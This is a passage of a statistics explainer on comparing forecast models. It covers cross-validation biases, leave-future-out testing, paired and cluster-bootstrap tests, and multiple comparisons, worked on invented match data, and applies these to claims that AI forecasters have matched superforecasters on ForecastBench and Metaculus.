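| Model D with added win and loss | 0.1394 | 0.1412 | 0.4221 | 0.4429 |

On the matches it learned from, model D beats both model A, which scores 0.1398 and 0.4449, and model B, which scores 0.1405 and 0.4232. Under cross-validation, model D has a worse Brier score than either of them. With the added win and loss, its log loss is better than model A's but worse than model B's.

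Leaving out one match at a time would have hidden model D's worst failure. When one of the two upsets is the test match, the other stays in the fitting data, so the forecast is 48 of 49, or 98%, instead of 100%. Model D would then have a finite log loss of 0.445, even without the added win and loss. But someone forecasting event 5 in advance would not have known about either upset.

### Pooling the forecasts or averaging by event

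The analyst can pool all the held-out forecasts and score them together, or score each event separately and average the results. Both methods give the same Brier score and log loss when all events have the same number of matches, as in the invented data. Otherwise the results can differ, because pooling weights every match equally while averaging weights every event equally.

Suppose event 5 had 100 matches instead of 20, with the same proportions of close matches and upsets. Model A's Brier score is 0.120 in each of the first four events and 0.219 in event 5. The average across events would still be 0.140, but the score pooled over all matches would be 0.175. The log loss would be 0.445 averaged across events and 0.633 pooled. Pooling suits a bettor who stakes the same amount on every match, while averaging suits someone who wants to know how the model is likely to do in the next event,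 whatever its size. The log-likelihood is a sum over matches, so it corresponds to pooling.

For some other measures, the choice matters even when the events are equally large. The c-statistic, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model ranks matches. The analyst pairs every match the named side won with every match it lost, and calculates the share of pairs in which the won match had the higher forecast. Ties count as half, so a model that cannot distinguish matches should score 0.5.

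Model C gives the same forecast to every match within an event, so its c-statistic is 0.5 in each event. Pooling the forecasts across events lowers it to 0.453 because event 5 has the highest forecast and the lowest win rate. Model C therefore seems to rank matches worse than chance, although it is not designed to rank them.

### The bias from leaving data out

Model C's low c-statistic is an example of a general bias, which Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) call distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Leaving out an event always moves the average of the fitting data in the opposite direction from the results left out. For example, leaving out an event with many upsets raises the base rate of the remaining data.

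The bias is easiest to see when the analyst leaves out one match at a time. For model C, the forecast is 77 of 99, or 77.8%, if the favourite won the match left out, and 78 of 99, or 78.8%, if the favourite lost. Every won match has a lower forecast than every lost match, so the c-statistic is 0, the worst possible value. Conversely, Austin and colleagues show that a rule that scores each case with minus the average outcome in its fitting data gets a perfect c-statistic of 1 on any data set, without learning anything about the cases.

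Leave-one-out cross-validation makes a real model look worse the closer its forecasts stay to the average of the fitting data. Austin and colleagues generated random data in which no model could do better than chance, and left out one case at a time. The mean c-statistic was 0.48 for random forests, which average many decision trees, but only 0.23 for a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its forecasts towards the average.

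Geroldinger and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 simulated settings with 50 or 100 cases and 1,000 data sets each. In the worst setting, the c-statistic was too low by 0.274 for ridge regression, which also shrinks its forecasts, and by about a quarter as much for ordinary logistic regression. But the cross-validated Brier scores for both methods were close to unbiased.

We can see why the Brier score escapes by working it out for a model that always forecasts the base rate w of n independent matches. If the analyst leaves out one match at a time, each forecast error becomes n/(n − 1) times as large as on the fitting data, so

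cross-validated Brier score = w(1 − w) × (n/(n − 1))²

If the true probability is q, the expected value of w(1 − w) is q(1 − q) × (n − 1)/n. The expected cross-validated score is therefore

q(1 − q) × n/(n − 1) = q(1 − q)(1 + 1/(n − 1))

The expected cross-validated score is exactly the expected score on a new match for someone who has estimated the base rate from n − 1 others. It is higher than the score on the fitting data by the appropriate amount. A small shift in the forecasts changes the squared errors only a little, but it can put every previously tied pair of matches in the wrong order.

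The bias can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong model when tuning by the c-statistic. Austin and colleagues reanalysed a study that predicted which cancer patients would have complications from immunotherapy. When they left out one patient at a time, the best c-statistic was 0.817, with a weak penalty. After they corrected the bias, the best penalty was at least 10,000 times as strong, and the c-statistic was 0.845.

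For each held-out case, their correction also removes a randomly chosen case with the opposite outcome from the fitting data, so the average stays the same in every fold. It also works for groups of cases. In our data, the analyst would drop two upsets when forecasting each of events 1 to 4, and two favourites' wins when forecasting event 5. The fitting data would then always contain 62 wins and 16 losses, so Model C would forecast 79.5% throughout and its c-statistic would be 0.5.

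This correction suits ranking measures but not the Brier score or the log loss. With it, Model C's Brier score would be 0.1718, almost as low as the 0.1716 on its own fitting data, because the correction also removes the real error that comes from not knowing the next event's base rate. For the c-statistic, a simpler solution is to calculate it within each event and average the results. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend several others, including leaving out pairs of cases with opposite outcomes, which can require fitting 2,500 models for 100 cases.

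### When later events inform earlier forecasts

Leave-one-event-out cross-validation ignores the order of events. When event 2 is the test, the model is trained on events 3, 4 and 5, which happened later. In the nflfastR test, the model that forecasts the 2005 season was trained on the 2006 season, including any change in how teams played. This is reasonable for Baldwin's main purpose, comparing plays from different eras, but that model could not have existed in 2005.

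Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that leaving out single observations gives too optimistic an estimate of how well a model will predict the future. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates this with a simulated series of 2,000 points, whose underlying value at each step is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. Given the values on both sides of a missing point, a model can fill it in with an error variance of 1/(1 + 0.9²), or 0.55. Forecasting the next point from the past alone gives a variance of 1, and forecasting ten steps ahead gives 4.6. A team's form changes in a similar way, so data on how it played in the month after a match help a model to "predict" that match.

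Bürkner and colleagues recommend leave-future-out cross-validation, in which the model learns only from the past. The analyst chooses a minimum number L of events to learn from, forecasts event L + 1 from the first L events, then event L + 2 from the first L + 1, and so on. With T events in total, the score is

sum, from t = L to T − 1, of ln(probability given to the results of event t + 1, after learning from events 1 to t)

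The method also works with the Brier score. Its main drawbacks are that the first L events are never used as tests and that the early forecasts are based on little data. For models that take a long time to fit, Bürkner and colleagues propose reweighting an earlier fit and refitting only when a diagnostic shows the weights have become unreliable.

For the invented data, let L be 1 and suppose the events took place in order. The table compares the two methods on events 2 to 5:

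| | Learning from all other events | Learning from earlier events only |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, Brier score | 0.1755 | 0.1750 |
| Model C, log loss | 0.5364 | 0.5351 |
| Model D with added win and loss, Brier score | 0.1458 | 0.1452 |
| Model D with added win and loss, log loss | 0.4602 | 0.4531 |

The models do slightly better here without the later events. Training on the two upsets in event 5 raised their predicted chance of upsets in lopsided matches in events 2 to 4, where there were none. Later results usually help when teams' strengths drift gradually, but they can make predictions worse when the last event is unlike the others.

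A variant that takes less computation leaves out only the latest season. *Methodology*, a chapter on forecasting National Football League games, does this with the 2016 season and compares candidate models mainly by Brier score and log loss. Allen and Savala's baseball test, which used the last four seasons, also tests on games played after the training games. But the more models an analyst compares on a single season, the more likely it is that the best-scoring model happened to suit that season. The analyst then needs a later season for a fair estimate of that model's score.

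The analyst also has to decide what a forecaster would have known on a given date. *Leave-Future-Out Beyond Time Series* (Naguib, 2026) describes this problem in cancer trials, where doctors measure tumours only at visits but a registry records deaths to the day. In one example, a patient's last visit was in week 14, the patient died in week 31, and the forecast date was week 40. Stopping the record at the last visit omits the known death, while treating the whole record as complete up to week 40 implies that the patient's tumour did not grow between weeks 14 and 31, when nobody had checked. Naguib therefore uses each type of information only up to the date when it was last available. In sport, an analyst should do the same for injury reports, betting odds and ratings, which websites sometimes revise after the event.

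Naguib also separates forecasts for patients already in the trial from forecasts for patients who have not yet joined. A similar distinction applies in sports between established and newly promoted teams, and testing them together may hide poor forecasts for the promoted teams.

Leaving out each event in turn works well when the relationship the model learns is stable, such as how often favourites win close matches, and when there are too few events to reserve some only for testing. If the model tracks the changing strength of teams or players, the analyst should use leave-future-out testing.

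### The log-likelihood as a sum of cross-validated scores

For a Bayesian model, the log-likelihood is itself a total of cross-validated log scores. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the unknown probabilities, and updates it after each result. The probability that it gives to all the results together, averaged over the prior, is called the marginal likelihood. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, and Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved versions of the same identity. In Fong and Holmes's form, for n matches,

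ln(marginal likelihood) = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ

Here S_p is the average log score per match when the analyst leaves out p matches, forecasts them from the other n − p, and averages over every possible choice of the p matches.

Three matches are enough to check this by hand. Suppose the favourite won two and lost one. A forecaster who starts out believing that all win probabilities are equally likely will forecast (wins + 1)/(matches + 2), which is the same as adding one win and one loss to the count. If the matches came in the order win, win, loss, the forecaster gave the results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Their product is 1/12, and its logarithm is −2.485. Cross-validation gives the same total:

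| Matches left out | Probabilities given to the matches left out | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 for each win, 1/4 for the loss | −0.924 |
| 2 | 2/3 in two cases, 1/3 in four cases | −0.868 |
| 3 | 1/2 for every match | −0.693 |
| Total | | −2.485 |

The identity holds because the three results have a joint probability of 1/12 in any order. The total Brier penalty depends on the order. Forecasting the matches one by one gives a total of 0.924 in the order win, win, loss, but 0.944 in the order loss, win, win. Fong and Holmes prove that only the log score always gives the same total in any order.

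If the probabilities are fixed in advance, as in model A, leaving out matches does not change them. Each of the hundred terms is −0.4449, and they add up to the log-likelihood of −44.49. The identity does not apply to the log-likelihood that software reports after fitting a model, because that figure is computed on the fitting data and makes flexible models look better than they are, as described above.

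Porta Mana prefers the log-likelihood to any single cross-validated score because it tests the model on every possible subset of the data. Fong and Holmes consider it a drawback that the total includes forecasts based on very few matches or none, because these depend mostly on the prior. About 10% of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

Fong and Holmes show the consequences with 100 simulated points scattered around a sloping straight line. With a very vague prior on the slope, the log marginal likelihood was −158.8 for a model with no slope and −160.8 for the correct model, so the wrong model scored higher. When they added up only the terms in which the model had at least 10% of the data to learn from, the correct model scored higher under all three priors they tried. They suggest setting aside 10% to 50% of the data for the model to learn from before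 scoring begins, much like the minimum number of events in leave-future-out testing.

The identity assumes that the order of the matches carries no information, which is rarely true within a tournament. It still holds with whole events as the units instead of matches, as long as the events are interchangeable and the model gives a joint probability to all the results of an event.

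## Judging whether a small difference is real

Model A's Brier score is better by 0.0006, and model B's log loss is better by 0.0217. Both gaps come from the same hundred matches, and a few different results could have changed either one. Before trusting a ranking, an analyst needs to know how much the gap would vary from one set of matches to another.

### The paired test

Since both models forecast the same matches, the analyst can subtract B's penalty from A's in each match. The test then needs only the mean of these paired differences d and their standard deviation s. For n matches,

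s² = (sum of (d − mean)²) / (n − 1)

standard error = s / √n

The standard error estimates how far the mean difference typically falls from its long-run value by chance. If the matches are independent and the models equally good, the mean difference is more than about two standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so analysts usually treat a difference that large as real.

For models A and B, only four differences are possible. A positive number favours B, because it means that A had the larger penalty:

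| Result | Matches | A minus B, Brier | A minus B, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, favourite won | 30 | +0.0375 | +0.080 |
| Close, favourite lost | 20 | −0.0625 | −0.134 |
| Lopsided, favourite won | 48 | −0.0016 | −0.036 |
| Lopsided, favourite lost | 2 | +0.0684 | +2.079 |

The same calculation works for every pair of models. The standard errors are in brackets:

| Pair | Brier difference | Log loss difference |
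|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.0006 (0.0036) | +0.0217 (0.0305) |
| A minus C | −0.032 (0.014) | −0.082 (0.064) |
| B minus C | −0.031 (0.010) | −0.104 (0.035) |

The hundred matches don't establish whether A or B is better on either score. A's lead in Brier score is about a fifth of its standard error, and B's lead in log loss is about seven tenths of its standard error. The matches do show that A has a better Brier score than C, by 2.3 standard errors, but they don't settle which of the two has the better log loss, because the two upsets raised A's log loss so much. B beats C by about three standard errors on both scores.

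Pairing matters because most of the variation in a score comes from the matches. An analyst who treated the Brier scores of A and B as coming from different matches would get a standard error of 0.027, more than seven times too large, and would also miss the difference between A and C.

Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, estimated that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in scores on ForecastBench. His forecasting system had a Brier Index of 73.3, against 70.5 for one from xAI. But xAI's system had forecast only the first of the two question sets, and Murphy's system did worse on that set than on the second. On the questions both systems had answered, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

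### How many matches a small difference needs

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of matches. If results kept the same proportions as in the hundred matches, A's lead in Brier score would reach two standard errors after about 12,800 matches, and B's lead in log loss after about 780. Major League Baseball takes more than five seasons to play 12,800 games.

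Even those numbers are too low to detect the difference reliably. If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference will be smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the analyst needs about twice as many matches, or 25,000 and 1,530.

We can also estimate the number of matches before collecting any data. Suppose one model states the true probability q and the other states p. The paired difference in Brier score is

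(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y)

Its mean is (p − q)² and its standard deviation is 2|p − q|√(q(1 − q)). The mean therefore reaches two standard errors when

n = 16q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

For matches between equal sides, q(1 − q) is 0.25, so n is 4/(p − q)²:

| Error in every forecast | Expected gap in Brier score | Matches for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 400 |
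| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 40,000 |

Allen and Savala used four baseball seasons, about 9,700 games, which is barely enough to detect a constant error of two percentage points. Switching from the Brier score to log loss does not help with errors this small, because it increases the expected difference in scores and the noise by about the same factor.

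### A result that depends on two matches

B leads in log loss by a total of 2.2 nats over the hundred matches. The two upsets contributed 4.2 nats in B's favour, so without them A would lead by 2.0. If just one of the 50 lopsided matches had been an upset, B would lead by only 0.06 nats.

The sample could easily have had no upsets. If favourites really win 96% of lopsided matches, a set of 50 such matches will contain no upsets about 13% of the time. A standard error also describes differences like these poorly, because 98 of them lie between −0.13 and +0.08 and the other two are 2.08. Confidence intervals based on a normal distribution are only rough until the data include many upsets.

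A Bayesian might read the same 2.2 nats quite differently. Whelan and Wodon (2020), in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey Using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*, propose comparing any two sets of forecasts by their Bayes factor, the probability one gave to the actual results divided by the probability the other gave to them. It shows how much the results should change the odds between the two models:

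odds after the results = Bayes factor × odds before the results

The Bayes factor for B over A is the exponential of the difference in their log-likelihoods, which is 8.8 here. Someone who began with no preference would now put the odds at about 9 to 1 in favor of B, or a 90% chance that B is the right model.

This sounds much stronger than a difference of 0.7 standard errors, partly because the calculation assumes that either A or B is exactly right. Neither model fits the results well, since A overstates the favourites' chances in lopsided matches and B overstates them in close ones. If we add a third candidate, the recalibrated forecasts of 62% and 95% learned from the earlier season of 1,000 matches, and give all three equal starting chances, the same results give the recalibrated forecasts 52%, A 5%, and B 43%, down from 90% when A and B were the only candidates.

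The Bayes factor also multiplies the matches' likelihood ratios together as if the matches were independent. Each upset multiplies the odds in B's favour by eight, but both happened in event 5 and may have had the same cause. If the second upset added no new information, the Bayes factor would be 1.1.

### When matches share conditions

Splitting the paired differences by event shows how much depends on event 5:

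| | A minus B, Brier | A minus B, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each of events 1 to 4 | −0.0020 | −0.021 |
| Event 5 | +0.0050 | +0.191 |
| All events | −0.0006 | +0.022 |
| Standard error from the five events | 0.0014 | 0.042 |

A leads on both scores in four of the five events, and B leads on both in event 5. The two totals rank A and B differently because the log loss gives event 5 much more weight than the Brier score does.

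We calculate the standard errors in the last row by treating each event's average as one observation, so n is 5. The standard error for the log loss is then 0.042 instead of 0.031, which means the hundred matches contain about as much information as 52 independent ones. With five events, a difference should also be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, rather than two, to count as established.

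For the Brier score, the standard error from events (0.0014) is smaller than the one from matches (0.0036), but only because the favourites in the invented data won exactly six close matches in every event. In real tournaments that number would typically vary by about 1.5 in either direction. When there are few events, it is safer to report both standard errors and rely on the larger.

#### Cricket, football and elections

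The problem is worse when a model updates its forecast during a match. Mishra (2026), in *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models*, studied forecasts of the chance that the side batting second wins a Twenty20 cricket match, updated at every ball. About 120 forecasts share one result. Mishra calculates that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of roughly √120, or 11. That factor would be exact if every ball in a match gave the same paired difference.

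The test set had 18,010 balls but only 164 matches, so Mishra resampled whole matches and kept the paired differences together. Giving recent seasons more weight improved the main model's log loss by 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.079. A gradient-boosted model using the same information beat the unweighted main model by 0.094, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.174.

The cricket results also contain a reversal like the one between A and B. The gradient-boosted model had a better log loss than a logistic regression on the required scoring rate alone (0.4374 against 0.4379) but a worse Brier score (0.1414 against 0.1404). The interval would have to be more than 40 times narrower than the one for the weighting of seasons to establish a gap of 0.0005 in log loss.

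Plays from the same game share a result, which also makes models harder to fit. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, simulated a simplified version of American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays. Because they wrote the rules, they could calculate the true win probability at every moment and compare it with a fitted model's estimate. In their simulation, plays from 4,101 games, the number in the real data set they were imitating, were only as useful for fitting a model as about half as many plays with independent results.

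Ordinary resampling gave Brill and colleagues intervals that were too narrow. The intervals had to average 6.3 percentage points wide to contain the true win probability 90% of the time. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), a related study of whether teams should go for it on fourth down, uses a version of the resampling that gives these wider intervals to show how confident a coach can be in each recommendation.

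Small differences between election forecasts are also hard to judge. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compares forecasts for 16 races as they stood the day before the vote. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. Both scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. The article gives no standard error.

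Five races account for practically the whole lead:

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Difference in Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | −0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | −0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | −0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | −0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | −0.018 |

Even if the two sources had agreed exactly on the other 11 races, the standard error would be about 0.007, so the lead of 0.015 would be only about two standard errors. The Democrat won all five races, and the superforecasters had given the Democrat the higher chance in each. If a national swing towards the Democrats decided those races together, they are closer to one successful forecast than to five.

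#### Resampling whole events

Mishra used a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws events at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and calculates the mean paired difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

With five events we can work out the answer exactly, because the result depends only on how often event 5 is drawn:

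| Times event 5 is drawn | Chance | A minus B, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −0.021 |
| 1 | 41% | +0.022 |
| 2 | 20% | +0.064 |
| 3 or more | 6% | +0.106 or more |

The 95% interval, −0.021 to +0.106, includes zero, and A leads in a third of the resamples. The lower end is the difference in events 1 to 4, because resampling cannot produce an event more favourable to A than those already in the data. A bootstrap from so few events cannot show how unusual the next one might be.

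Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, forecast whether a language model would name particular brands when asked for recommendations. Each round of testing had 648 outcomes, but they came from only nine families of questions, each translated and repeated several times. Żatuchin resampled the nine families and calls the resulting intervals approximate. In one comparison, a forecast based on each question's history beat one based on the brand alone by 0.053 in Brier score, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.086.

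A sign-flip test doesn't rely on a bell curve. If two models are equally good, a difference in one event could equally well have had the opposite sign. The analyst tries every combination of signs, and p is the share that give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. Żatuchin's nine families allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. When one forecast won in all nine, only two combinations were as extreme, so p was 2/512, or 0.0039. Five tournaments allow only 32 combinations, so p can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can't reach the usual 5% level however consistent the results.

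#### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often forecast one series over time, so their errors may be related to those just before them. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a paired test that allows for this. For forecasts made h steps ahead,

DM = mean difference / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ₍ₕ₋₁₎) / n)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the paired differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If the differences tend to stay positive or negative for several steps, the covariances are positive and the test is less likely to find a significant difference. When forecasts look only one step ahead, h is 1 and the formula nearly matches the ordinary paired test, which gives 0.7 for A and B in log loss.

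The test suits forecasts that have a natural order, such as those for weekly rounds of a league. If each round contains many matches, the analyst should average the differences within rounds first. With few rounds, the test tends to produce too many false positives. Resampling whole events is simpler when the events have no meaningful order.

### Why similar models are the hardest to compare

Models A and B made their forecasts before the first match. In cross-validation, however, each match is used to test the model in one fold and to fit it in the others, so the paired differences are not independent even if the matches are. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) explains that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in every case, and that the usual standard error is often too small.

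The standard error of a difference in log score can be unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model explains, or when there are few observations. More data usually helps when there are few observations, but it doesn't always help with models that make similar predictions.

Suppose a simple model is correct and a larger one adds an input that has no real effect. Sivula and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated difference stays skewed however much data the analyst collects, with its skewness approaching −2.83 (a bell curve has a skewness of 0). In their simulations with 128 observations, the estimated and true differences were also strongly negatively correlated when the models made similar predictions. This is probably because a chance pattern that makes the useless input look helpful in cross-validation also makes the larger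 model rely on it more, so it forecasts new data worse.

A larger sample does not always keep cross-validation from selecting a model with an unnecessary input. In the simplest version of the problem, where the amount of noise is known, it makes this mistake in about 16% of data sets, whether they contain a thousand observations or a million. The mistake barely affects the forecasts, since the models with and without the input perform almost equally well, but the analyst may wrongly conclude that the input matters.

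Sivula and colleagues also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights instead of assuming a bell curve, but it had no practical benefit in their experiments. When there are outliers, they recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them.

A paired test also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. When Turtel and colleagues trained the same language model three times with different random seeds, its Brier score varied by more than the gap between the best two versions. To compare two training methods, an analyst needs several runs of each as well as enough questions.

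### When many forecasters compete

A 5% risk of error applies to one comparison. An analyst who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models has a 64% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one difference is real. Picking the leader from a table also raises the risk of error, because among 100 equally good forecasters, the luckiest should be about 2.5 standard errors ahead of the average.

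Two corrections for multiple tests are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false finding unlikely but also misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the k results with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less.

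Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to ForecastBench, where many of the questions come from prediction markets. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market's own price. After correction, 442 were worse than the price and none was better. Two came close:

| Forecaster | Lead over the market price in Brier score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
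| System from Cassi AI | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

With 527 tests, a p-value of 0.004 would pass the correction only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low. Dominus estimated that about 90 of the entries might have been exactly as good as the market price. If so, about two of them would be this far ahead by chance.

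Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to read these two p-values without correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less so for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had ranked first on many of the same questions.

Testers can keep luck in the selection scores from biasing a comparison by choosing the competitors on separate data. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the teams on 99 other questions.

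Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the language model did, and the version with more reasoning won every time. If the pairs were independent, the p-value would be 1/256, or 0.004. But Metaculus warns that all eight pairs answered the same questions, so a few questions that rewarded longer reasoning could have influenced every pair.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters?

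In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. On a bell curve, a p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard error, and 0.14 to just over one.

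High p-values like these mean that the data have not established a difference. A difference may still exist, because a test with too few questions will give a high p-value whether or not there is one. Models A and B are also statistically indistinguishable after a hundred matches.

An analyst who wants to claim that two models are equal should say in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. For the difference in Brier score between A and B, the interval of two standard errors either side of the mean runs from −0.008 to +0.007. Someone who had decided that differences below 0.01 do not matter could call the two models equal. In log loss the interval runs from −0.039 to +0.083, so B could still have a large advantage.

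ForecastBench has very few human forecasts to base such an interval on. Dominus found that the superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had an answer by August 2026. Cassi's lead over them, measured against the market price, is 0.0220 − 0.0173 = 0.0047. If the two results are independent, Dominus's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly, about 770 of the superforecasters' market questions would need answers to establish a gap that small.

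The AI systems also answered different questions from the superforecasters, so a paired test is impossible. ForecastBench instead adjusts for difficulty, on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' mix of questions had favoured them and found almost no effect. The published index is harder to interpret because its scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. As a result, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed.

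Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they usually discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Adding more questions would not correct for this difference in working conditions, because a standard error measures only chance. Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems merely adjust market prices. An earlier ForecastBench analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices in its prompt.

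Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question about copying is reasonable. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries score no higher. Cassi's system scores 76.6, so it adds something to the price it was given. The superforecasters also saw market prices.

Early results can also reverse. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on that leaderboard, which covers only questions generated from data series such as stock prices.

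The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It writes that its comparison grows less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than AI outperformance. Later summaries can be less careful. In November 2026, Alexander cited the July result and a Metaculus contest in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance".

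The Metaculus tournaments give better evidence of near-equality because both teams answered the same questions. The tournaments use a paired log score, 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome:

| Tournament | Bot team minus professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

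The spring result suggests that any lead the professionals had was below about 0.05 nats per question, a quarter of their lead a year earlier, but it does not establish that they were ahead. Metaculus would need about 840 questions, rather than 99, for a gap of 1.25 points to reach two standard errors.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that the professionals led the next tournament by 0.26 points (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, larger than in spring, so the smaller gap is not stronger evidence that the teams are equal. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

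The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026. If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, the institute can run a paired test and group questions that depend on the same news. Good Judgment warns that a new round like the last one would only postpone the problem of an outdated human score.

### What to report

A reader can judge a small difference between two forecasters if the analyst reports:

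1. **The sample.** Give the number of matches and the number of events, since the second may limit the evidence more.
2. **The paired difference.** For both scores, give the mean difference, its standard error and which direction favours which model.
3. **The uncertainty between events.** Give a standard error from event averages or an interval from resampling whole events. With fewer than about ten events, show the difference for each one.
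4. **The matches that matter most.** List the largest paired differences, and give the total without them if one or two decide the ranking.
5. **The number of comparisons.** Count every model, version and score tried, including those that did badly. Say which comparison the analyst chose in advance and how the p-values of the others were corrected.
6. **The margin for equality.** Anyone claiming that two forecasters are equally good should state the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the interval lies inside it.
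7. **How the forecasts were made.** Say whether each model was fixed beforehand or fitted by cross-validation, and how many times any random training was repeated.
8. **The forecasts themselves.** Publish every probability, outcome and event label, so that others can rerun the test or group the matches differently.
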